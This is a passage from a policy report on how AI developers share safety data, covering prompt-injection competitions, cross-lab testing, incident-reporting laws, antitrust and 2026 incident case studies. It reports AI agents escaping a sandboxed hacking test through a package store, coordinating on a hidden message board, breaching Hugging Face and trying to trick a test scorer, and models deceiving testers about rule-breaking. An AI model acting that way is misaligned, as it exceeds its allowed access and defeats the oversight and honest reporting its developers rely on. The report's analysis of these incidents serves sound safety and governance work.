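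Later releases have been less complete. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, runs a safety test called AILuminate that uses 24,000 English prompts. Half of them form the official test, which MLCommons keeps hidden so that developers cannot train their models on it. It has published a sample of 1,200 prompts under a Creative Commons licence. The hidden half still improves safety if developers care about their scores.

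Competitions produce attacks on many companies' models at once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks. The competitors hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

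The organisers gave each developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the full collection to the British and American government institutes that test AI. They published 95 attacks on a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, about 1 per cent of the successful attacks. They chose attacks that had failed against every closed model, meaning one that outsiders cannot download.

That choice makes the release safe but nearly useless to most other developers, because those attacks do not affect their models. The competition also found strategies that worked on several companies' models. A developer would learn most from seeing how these strategies worked on its competitors' models, but the terms of the release withheld that information unless the strategies had also worked on its own. Government bodies hold the complete set, so they could share the common patterns.

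Publication suits old attacks, weak attacks and samples of tests. An attack usually becomes safe to publish once developers have learned to block it, and by then rivals need it less. Anthropic's 2022 corpus is still a useful introduction to how people abuse chatbots, and it helped academic researchers who had no such data of their own, but a leading developer in 2026 would learn little from it about attacks on agents.

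### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and both published the results. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that OpenAI called this the "first major cross-lab exercise in safety and alignment testing". The models were already on the market. According to iAfrica, though, each company gave the other special access to versions with fewer safeguards, which makes it easier to see how the model itself behaves.

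Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for behaviors including sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with the user), whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to assist misuse. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* (2025) reports that the exercise revealed flaws in both companies' products and produced ideas for better tests. According to Mint, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken a rule, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm.

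Each company thus received a record of its own model's faults from people with different habits and tools. Such a record can be more useful to a developer than one of another model's faults, because the developer doesn't have to work out whether the same problems affect its own model. It is also easier for the tester to share, since it reveals the tester's methods but none of its failures. The company that receives the data is the one embarrassed by it, and in 2025 both companies accepted this on equal terms.

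It is less clear whether the models became safer as a result. OpenAI said GPT-5, released that August, was much less sycophantic than its predecessor. But OpenAI had other reasons to work on sycophancy, and GPT-5 came out before the two companies published their findings. Neither company has published a before-and-after measurement of a fault the other found.

The same summer as the exercise, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken terms that forbid using it to build competing products, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. Rivals can apparently cooperate on safety testing during commercial disputes, at least when they arrange it case by case.

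Attempts to make such testing permanent have gone less well. In September 2026 the press reported on a legally binding agreement under which OpenAI and Anthropic would regularly test each other's models, but the reports disagree about its status. Mint described negotiations in progress. The original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* (2026), has a headline in the past tense. A summary of it on a Chinese financial news site, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* (2026), places the discussions between the companies and their lawyers "earlier this year". Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays an account that the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons" after reaching the contract-drafting stage.

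The talks had therefore most likely failed before the public heard of them. Ehsan's account relies on a podcast's summary of other reporting, but it fits the headline and the Chinese summary better than Mint's does. Neither company had announced a signed agreement when OpenAI named its four evaluators in November.

The draft terms are informative even if nobody signed them. Each company would have had access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, through an API, which lets software send requests to a model. Each would have promised not to retain the other's data. That promise guards against distillation, because a tester that kept thousands of a rival's answers could use them to copy the model. It would also stop the tester from keeping a collection of the rival's failures and training its own safeguards on it. The tested company would be warned of its model's failures,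 but the tester would gain little besides experience.

Ehsan argues that cross-testing almost certainly cannot remain voluntary, because showing a competitor where a developer's model breaks immediately hurts that developer commercially, while everybody shares the safety benefit. He also quotes Elon Musk, who runs xAI, as saying that "the liability in that case would be enormous" if a developer released a model after a rival had warned about it. Unless the law requires all developers to undergo the tests, the first company to agree to them accumulates a record of such warnings that its competitors don't have.

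The argument is plausible, but it does not fit the facts perfectly. OpenAI and Anthropic published each other's criticisms in 2025, though they could have declined to take part. Musk has in mind a warning before release, but the 2025 exercise and the 2026 draft agreement covered only models that customers were already using. A warning about a model already on sale can still support a lawsuit if the developer does nothing, but it does not require the developer to delay a launch. Fear of liability may have ended the talks, but so may a dispute over access or a change of priorities after that summer's incidents.

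That September, Musk proposed a much wider scheme in which xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies would let competitors test their models before release. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* (2026) reports that he said the rival developers had not accepted. The proposal would cover exactly the models that OpenAI and Anthropic had left out of their draft. It would help most with safety, because a developer can fix a fault before anyone is harmed, but it would also show competitors a product months before its launch.

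### A standards body of the developers' own

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been planning an organisation to set common rules. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The organisation's provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. By November the companies had not announced its launch.

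The companies originally wanted the government involved. This plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). According to 李 (2026, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*), the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would go further.

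The body would write rules for reporting safety incidents, support independent testing of models before release, work out how developers should fulfil their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should run tests itself. Some doubted that the US government's testing centre had the resources to keep up with the most advanced models.

Common rules for incident reports could make sharing easier. If every developer recorded the same facts about an accident in the same form, competitors could use the records with less effort, and analysts could combine records from several companies. But the accounts of the plan leave unclear whether developers would receive one another's reports. A rule that covered only reports to the authority would improve the records without giving competitors access to them.

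The planners' model is FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA by law, and a government agency supervises it. But a developer could ignore the new authority, whose enforcement powers the companies had not set out. Meta may be the first company to test that authority. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products. Yet Meta is one of the six members of the Forum's pool, so a company can evidently favour exchanging data with its competitors and still object to letting them help write its rules.

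李 reports that the planners did not expect to evaluate Meta or most developers of open models in the first round, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worried that the body would become a barrier to entry and exclude such developers from writing the standards. If only members could see incident records, only their users would benefit from them.

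### Which data move

Developers have been most willing to share data about outsiders, such as attackers or companies that copy models. They have also been willing to tell rivals about faults in the rivals' own models. In both cases, the sender reveals little about itself. The Forum's jailbreak repositories are the important exception, because a collection of successful attacks may expose the sender's weaknesses.

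These arrangements hardly cover records of a developer's own accidents. The Forum prefers voluntary channels for near misses, but none of the three categories in its agreement explicitly mentions near misses or incidents. A member could perhaps describe the cause of an accident as a vulnerability, or report a near miss involving an agent under the autonomy category. In 2026 developers published accounts of some incidents, mostly after an attack had already become public, and competitors could read them along with everyone else.

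Developers may be withholding these records for fear of losing customers to a safer rival, or for fear of lawsuits and embarrassment. The public evidence slightly favours the second explanation, because the same companies exchange jailbreaks, which took skilled work to collect, more readily than logs, which took almost none. But some of those jailbreaks may have been easy to find, and the logs may contain personal data.

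Secrecy weakens any such judgement, because the absence of public evidence is a poor guide when the contracts forbid people to talk. The Forum's members may be exchanging incident records under another heading, and vendors may be selling the same corpus to all of them. A regulator that wanted to know whether voluntary supply was failing would need at least the number of records each member contributed, how long the others took to act on them, and vendors' standard terms.

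Even without any of this, an outsider could get some evidence of whether the Forum's pool works. Suppose a researcher finds 40 mild jailbreaks that work on the models of two Forum members and one non-member, reports 20 of them to the first member only, and keeps the other 20 back for comparison. If the reported jailbreaks stopped working on the second member's model sooner than the unreported ones, but the non-member's model showed no such difference, the most likely reason would be that the first member had shared them through the pool. The researcher would have to avoid reporting programmes that require secrecy. The test would also leave two companies uninformed while it ran, so it is unsuitable for the dangerous jailbreaks that the Forum mainly exists to share.

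## What the law makes developers disclose and lets them share

A member of the Frontier Model Forum's pool can keep an accident secret from its competitors but may still have to report it to the government. California has required developers to report the most serious incidents to the state since 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois will do the same from 1 January 2027. A similar duty has applied in the European Union since August 2025. These laws all require disclosure to an authority, but none requires a developer to give competitors its logs, red-team corpus or any other raw safety data.

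### The incidents that developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or have started to. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their alteration or theft, if someone dies or suffers injury as a result
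- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become reality
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

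Two other states, New York and Illinois, use almost the same definitions. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and its final text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* began as SB 315. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act instead imposes a broad duty to report "serious incidents". The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers may sign to help show that they comply with the Act, adds deadlines and details.

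| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | The same four | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights duties. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
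| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); a suitable public authority if the risk is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority if the risk is imminent | The state's emergency agency and Attorney General; a suitable authority if the risk is imminent | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
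| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| What reaches other developers | No reports; possibly an anonymised annual summary | No reports; possibly an anonymised annual summary | No reports; possibly an anonymised annual summary | No reports |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | In force; the Commission has had power to fine since August 2026 |

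None of the three states requires developers to report a jailbreak that a tester finds before anyone misuses it. Most near misses are not reportable either, because only the deception clause can apply to an event that harmed nobody. The state laws therefore don't cover most of what a red-team corpus contains. The European code goes a little further by calling for developers to report relevant patterns they noticed before an incident, which may include near misses.

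In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was measuring their ability to hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that California's SB 53 did not require a report, because the attack killed or injured nobody, caused no catastrophic harm and happened during a safety evaluation.

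The last reason is doubtful. SB 53 mentions evaluations only in its deception clause, which excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. If the agents also deceived OpenAI's monitors in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk, the company may have had to report the incident. KQED adds that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, but such contact doesn't give competitors a record of the incident.

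When a reporting deadline starts matters more than how long it is. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that suspects deception could put off the investigation that would confirm it. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait for a final conclusion, but it can still avoid learning the facts. Laube and Böhme identified this difficulty in punishing firms that fail to report breaches. None of the three states sets a minimum period for keeping the logs that would help an investigator.

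All frontier developers must report, but these laws impose civil penalties for failing to do so only on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

### Where the reports go

A report to one of the three states needs little more than the date, the reason the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. An engineer at another company could not reconstruct an attack from that or train a classifier on it. Under the European code, developers are asked to report the chain of events and analyze the root cause, then submit a final report after resolving the incident. The AI Office may therefore receive incident records that are much closer to usable, but nothing obliges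 it to share them with other developers.

In California and Illinois, officials may forward a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they must first give serious weight to trade secrets and security. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a similar power in New York. The New York regulator may consider the need to coordinate with "other entities", but the law allows it to send reports only to government bodies. Competitors cannot obtain the reports through public-records requests, because all three laws exempt them. CalMatters (2025) noted soon after California passed SB 53 that the law's transparency measures do not provide full public visibility.

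Competitors may learn something from the states' annual summaries, which will probably become public, but slowly. Each state must send its governor and legislators anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Suppose a developer discovers a reportable incident on 4 January 2027 and immediately has enough facts to trigger New York's and Illinois' reporting deadlines. It must report to those two states by 7 January and to California by 19 January. The incident might first appear in California's and New York's summaries in January 2028, and Illinois has until January 2029 to produce its first summary. By comparison, Sangfor could update its guardrail within a day of getting examples.

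The summaries may also contain little detail. Few companies train models this large, so a detailed description of an accident could identify the developer even without naming it. The agencies must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and a cautious official might publish only the number of accidents.

California's first summary of incident reports is due from 1 January 2027, and even a count would be new information. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page that links to the state's confidential reporting portal, does not list the number of reports received, and New York and Illinois have not yet begun to collect them. If California's count is zero, readers will not know whether there were no qualifying incidents or whether developers failed to notice or report them.

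An agency could issue a warning without sharing the report behind it. For example, after an agent escaped from a test, officials could advise all developers to check the internal service from which their agents download software. The state laws do not require such warnings or set a procedure for them. Cal OES staff could copy the model of the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a cybersecurity network that Cal OES already offers Californian public bodies free membership in. The Cal OES page describes no equivalent for AI developers.

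New York has the most room to improve its rules. The RAISE Act authorises the new office to consider further reporting or publication rules, on matters such as "post-critical safety incident information" and "sharing plans and protocols". The office might use this power to make developers publish the technical lessons of an incident or explain how they would share them. It would probably need a new law to order a developer to give its red-team corpus to a competitor, since the provision mentions only reporting and publication.

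SB 53 requires large developers to publish an explanation of how they manage catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments and the results. Competitors can already read these disclosures, but developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. A competitor can therefore learn what a developer assessed without getting the test questions or the transcripts.

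Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the first state to do so for frontier developers. A developer must publish a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor can see unredacted material, but the developer may forbid copying and restrict note-taking. The audits will check whether developers follow their own safety rules, and a rival could learn from the failures described in the published reports. The auditors will be no freer to share what they saw than the embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic.

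### Proposals for wider reporting

Critics of SB 53 want it to make developers report incidents that harm fewer people. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". He published the recommendations on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they would expand incident reporting, require independent testing at every stage of a model's life and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

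The recommendations are not yet law. If California adopts them, the state would probably learn of more escapes like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. Other developers would learn of these escapes only if the legislature also changed the rules on who may receive a report, or if Cal OES began issuing warnings.

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a broad AI law in June 2026 and later split it into separate bills. They introduced the part on the most powerful models as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill would require frontier developers to report safety incidents, open their work to independent reviewers, prepare plans for severe risks and publish details of their models.

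In mid-September, the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said a combined package could be ready for a vote in December. The original draft would override state laws on how developers build models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

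Anthropic has written a rival proposal, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes as an early, private draft that the company has shared with members of Congress. Developers would report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators would register with the department, review each developer regularly and report any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours. A confidentiality clause in an existing contract could hardly stop an evaluator from making a report that federal law required, but the report would go to the government, not to the evaluator's other clients.

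Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting. Neither Saxena nor Baker Botts mentions any provision in the two bills for sending reports to competing developers. A single federal report would save developers from writing three state ones, and the state laws already make this possible by letting their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule. But if Congress overrode the RAISE Act completely, New York might lose its power to write rules on sharing before using it.

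### A report that reaches rivals as well

Kolt and colleagues' responsible-reporting proposal would go further than any of these laws, because developers would inform one another as well as the government. What each recipient received would depend on how sensitive the information is and what that recipient could do with it.

Suppose an agent under test escapes through the service that supplies its software. Under the proposal, the government could receive the developer's name, details of how it trained the model and its list of known software vulnerabilities. Competitors that contribute their own reports would learn how the agent got out and which safeguards failed, but not the developer's name or its training methods. They could then look for the same weakness in their own systems.

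A state could adopt much of this design by adding contributing developers to the list of bodies that may receive reports. It would also have to decide who writes the version for competitors. The developer understands the incident best, but it has a commercial reason to leave out the most useful parts. An agency has no such reason, but it would need engineers who can tell which details would help attackers more than defenders. Gillian Hadfield, one of Kolt's co-authors, was among the experts who advised on California's November recommendations, but the published outline does not mention sharing reports with competitors.

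Such a law would be much less likely to discourage developers from looking for risks than one requiring them to hand over a red-team corpus for free, because an account of an accident usually costs far less to produce. The account could still damage the developer's reputation if competitors guessed whose accident it was.

Developers can also adopt the proposal voluntarily, but they then have to make sure that competition law allows them to talk to each other.

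### Competition law and the call for a waiver

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat price fixing and the division of markets as automatically illegal. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. An exchange of jailbreaks would most likely fall under the rule of reason, but a company's lawyers cannot be certain of the outcome.

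Felstead (2026) says in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that this uncertainty deters useful cooperation. He quotes Anthropic's statement that clearer rules would help determine how developers can work together on safety standards. He also suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 tests to released models because access to unreleased ones would have attracted more scrutiny. They may equally have wanted to keep new products secret, so the limit is weak evidence of the law's effect. The companies' uncertainty about sharing data on distillation is better evidence, because they had a strong commercial reason to cooperate on it and still held back.

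In April 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) addressed a similar worry in a policy statement. They said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the statement covered technical material, such as signs of an attack and defensive measures. The agencies' assurance did not extend to exchanges about prices, output, customers, costs or business plans.

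By analogy, developers should be fairly safe in exchanging jailbreaks, traces of attackers and the causes of accidents. An agreement on when to release models, or how fast to develop them, is much riskier because it limits output. Some safety data fall between these cases, such as test results for an unreleased model. A competitor may learn about a dangerous ability from them, but it also learns what the next product can do. Developers could reduce the risk by describing the failure and leaving out the model's other scores and its release date.

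Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange cyber threat indicators and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes without violating the antitrust laws. Felstead thinks some AI safety research might already fit the Act's wording, but he recommends an explicit exemption for the risks of frontier models.

Felstead also proposes amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss, whereas plaintiffs in ordinary antitrust cases can recover three times their loss. If a collaboration cost its customers $10 million, they could claim $10 million under the Act instead of $30 million. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, and he would change it to allow pauses in development that respond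 to a specific danger.

Changes that need no legislation would be quicker. In December 2024 the authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described "safety zones" for agreements unlikely to do harm. Felstead wants them to issue updated guidelines that cover AI safety research. Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a "business review", a statement of how the department would apply the law to a planned exchange.

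Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow waiver that would let developers coordinate on safety. OpenAI says its current talks with other developers do not need one. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have questioned whether such protection would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September 2026 that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies could use the two together to keep out new competitors. Ferguson had opposed the 2024 withdrawal of the collaboration guidelines, so his objection to an exemption does not mean he objects to guidance.

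Other officials doubt that the law is an obstacle. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argued that legitimate cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because the antitrust laws do not prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, alluded to the 2014 statement and said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting".

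Much of this disagreement disappears when each kind of cooperation is considered separately. Kanter is probably right about incident records and jailbreaks, which resemble the material covered by the 2014 statement. The Frontier Model Forum's members have exchanged such material under their agreement since 2025. An exemption would matter more for a joint pause, but Ferguson's concern is also strongest there, because a pause agreed among leading developers could protect them from competition.

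For safety data, new guidance looks like the better remedy. It would not fully protect developers, because private plaintiffs and state authorities could still sue, and guidance can influence courts but not bind them. Mondaq's analysis also advises companies to consider whom their cooperation excludes. A pool of six large companies is easier to defend if smaller developers can join on reasonable terms. Including them would also protect more users.

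Even a complete exemption would not give a developer a reason to share. If competition is fierce, there might still be no price for the corpus that both developer A and developer B would accept. An exemption helps only when both companies would gain from an exchange that the law prevents.

### Privacy, trade secrets and lawsuits

A misuse log can contain a customer's medical questions or a company's source code as well as the attack. European data-protection law requires a legal ground for passing personal data to another company. Network security counts as a legitimate interest, but only as far as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. A developer could therefore more easily justify sharing an attacker's technical traces than thousands of complete conversations.

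A developer seldom needs to share users' conversations. Peng and colleagues used one successful example of an attack, along with machine-written variants of it, to protect a model against that type of attack. An engineer can rewrite the original prompt to remove personal details, check that the new version still gets past the model's safeguards, and share that version. This method suits jailbreaks better than accidents, because someone investigating an accident may need to know exactly what the user asked and what the agent did next.

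Trade-secret law protects information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Publishing information therefore ends its protection, but sharing it through a pool with confidentiality rules can preserve it. The pool still relies on its members' honesty, because a developer may struggle to prove that a competitor improved its product by using a shared record rather than its own research.

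The state laws protect trade secrets mainly by letting developers redact what they publish and by making officials cautious about passing reports on. This keeps commercially valuable methods from competitors, but it can also withhold the details that would make a warning useful. A developer could call almost any safeguard a trade secret. SB 53 requires developers to describe each redaction in a published document and give the reason for it, as far as they can without revealing the secret.

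The records exemptions stop journalists and competitors from demanding the government's copy of a report, but a court can still order the developer to produce its own copy in a case brought by an injured person. New York and Illinois do not let private individuals sue for a breach of their reporting laws, and only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties under SB 53. All three laws leave other legal claims intact, so a victim could still sue for negligence and use the developer's account of the accident as evidence.

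A report can also lead to a penalty. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, and a frank accident report may reveal that a developer broke its own framework. In Illinois the report goes directly to the Attorney General, the only official who can bring a case for civil penalties over such a breach. None of the three states offers a safe harbour to a developer that reports promptly and honestly.

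### Whether a duty to report discourages sharing

The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less with one another if joining a pool exposes them to a duty to report. New York's and Illinois' deadlines could have this effect. Suppose developer A tells developer B how an agent deceived its monitors, and B then finds signs of the same behaviour in its own logs, in circumstances serious enough to meet the legal definition. B now has 72 hours to tell the state. A cautious lawyer at B might have preferred not to receive the warning, and one at A might prefer not to send it in case B's report names A as the source.

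At present, a rival's warning should seldom create a duty to report, because few events qualify. A developer warned about a jailbreak has nothing to report unless the jailbreak has already led to one of the four kinds of incident. If California requires developers to report many more losses of control, the state will learn of more incidents, but warnings between competitors will also have legal consequences more often.

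Keeping reports confidential and protecting developers from penalties could limit the effect. In the earlier example, a developer stood to gain 1 from an investigation but stopped looking because it would lose 1.5 by reporting the result. Suppose 0.7 of that loss comes from publicity and 0.8 from legal risk. If the report stays confidential, the developer loses only 0.8 and gains 0.2 overall by investigating. If instead publicity accounts for 0.4 and legal risk for 1.1, investigating leaves the developer 0.1 worse off even with confidentiality. The state must then also reduce the legal risk, for example by promising not to use the report to impose penalties.

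The three state laws keep reports confidential but do not promise that reporting won't be held against the company. Legislators could add a limited promise that the Attorney General would not use a timely report as evidence against the company that made it, but could still penalise the company on other evidence. They could also let a developer leave the source of a competitor's warning out of its report. Prosecutors would lose some cases they might otherwise have won, and a company might hurry to report an incident mainly to protect itself. Courts could still order disclosure of the report in a victim's lawsuit. Legislators could prevent that too, but it would be much harder to justify to the victim.

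A reporting duty can also make sharing easier. A developer that has already investigated an accident and written a report for the government needs little extra work to prepare a version for its competitors. It may also gain less from keeping the accident secret once officials know what happened, particularly if they might warn the industry themselves.

California offers little evidence so far on whether mandated disclosure discourages voluntary sharing. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). By April, three of the Forum's members had begun to exchange information about distillation, so the law's reporting duty evidently did not end voluntary sharing among them. But the duty covered so few incidents that they had little reason to fear it.

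## Case reports from the AI agent incidents of 2026

Few of the AI incidents reported in 2026 clearly met California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the companies involved mostly decided for themselves whom to tell and when. Enough dates are public to follow the records in three cases: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face; models from Anthropic, Meta and Google attacked real companies during faulty security tests; and OpenAI's agents entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

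Outsiders learn of an incident only when the developer, the victim, a contractor or a journalist discloses it, so the three cases cannot show how often developers keep incidents secret. The cases also leave out any breach prevented by a private warning from one company to another, which would be the best evidence for voluntary sharing.

### The breach of Hugging Face

ExploitGym, the test that led to the breach, is a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. The agents worked in sealed environments and could fetch software only through Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own network. They used Artifactory to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

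| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training start a message board in Artifactory and reach the internet through it | A team at OpenAI, around 26 May |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects agents scanning the network | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of Artifactory | Response staff; JFrog, which OpenAI tells about the software flaw |
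| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | The public |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the breach to its own test | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public, including rival developers |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports | The public |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several of these signs. More than six weeks before the breach, a team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. But the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the board and its significance in early July, according to OpenAI, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Because these leaders had not recognised the danger, OpenAI could hardly have warned competitors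 about it.

The software flaws were reported sooner than the agents' behaviour. OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw within a day of discovering that agents controlled Artifactory. JFrog could then repair it for all its customers, including any rival developer that used the product. Software companies have long reported flaws to one another, but they had no comparable routine for reporting that agents were leaving each other notes. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the first disclosure of the agents' message board to a security conference on 5 August, ten weeks after OpenAI's team noticed it. Reporting the first flaw did not prevent the breach, because the agents found another flaw in Artifactory on 8 July.

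Rivals seem to have learned of the incident from the public announcement. OpenAI's technical report mentions no separate notice to a competitor or a government, although the company told Bloomberg about contact with authorities. The report also does not mention the Frontier Model Forum's pool, but members may have used it without saying so.

In a short announcement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) explained that its models had escaped from an isolated test through an unknown flaw in the package store and had broken into Hugging Face to find test solutions. Two days later, Anthropic began to search the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. It stopped all such tests the same day, and by 24 July it had found three incidents. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic attributes the review to OpenAI's announcement and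 promises to expand its monitoring of test transcripts and check its testing contractors more rigorously.

This is good evidence that one developer's disclosure can lead another to improve its safety, because Anthropic names the disclosure as the cause and the dates fit. A few paragraphs were enough, because Anthropic already had the transcripts it needed but had lacked a reason to search them.

### What the August reports contained

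OpenAI's 37-page technical report includes details that other developers can use directly. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Any developer that runs a similar test can look for impossible tasks and remove them. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded its models during training for getting around obstacles by unintended means, and that this behaviour became more common as training went on.

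OpenAI also invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and took no payment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions online. The difference matters to other developers because keeping answers off the internet would not stop agents looking for information about the scorer.

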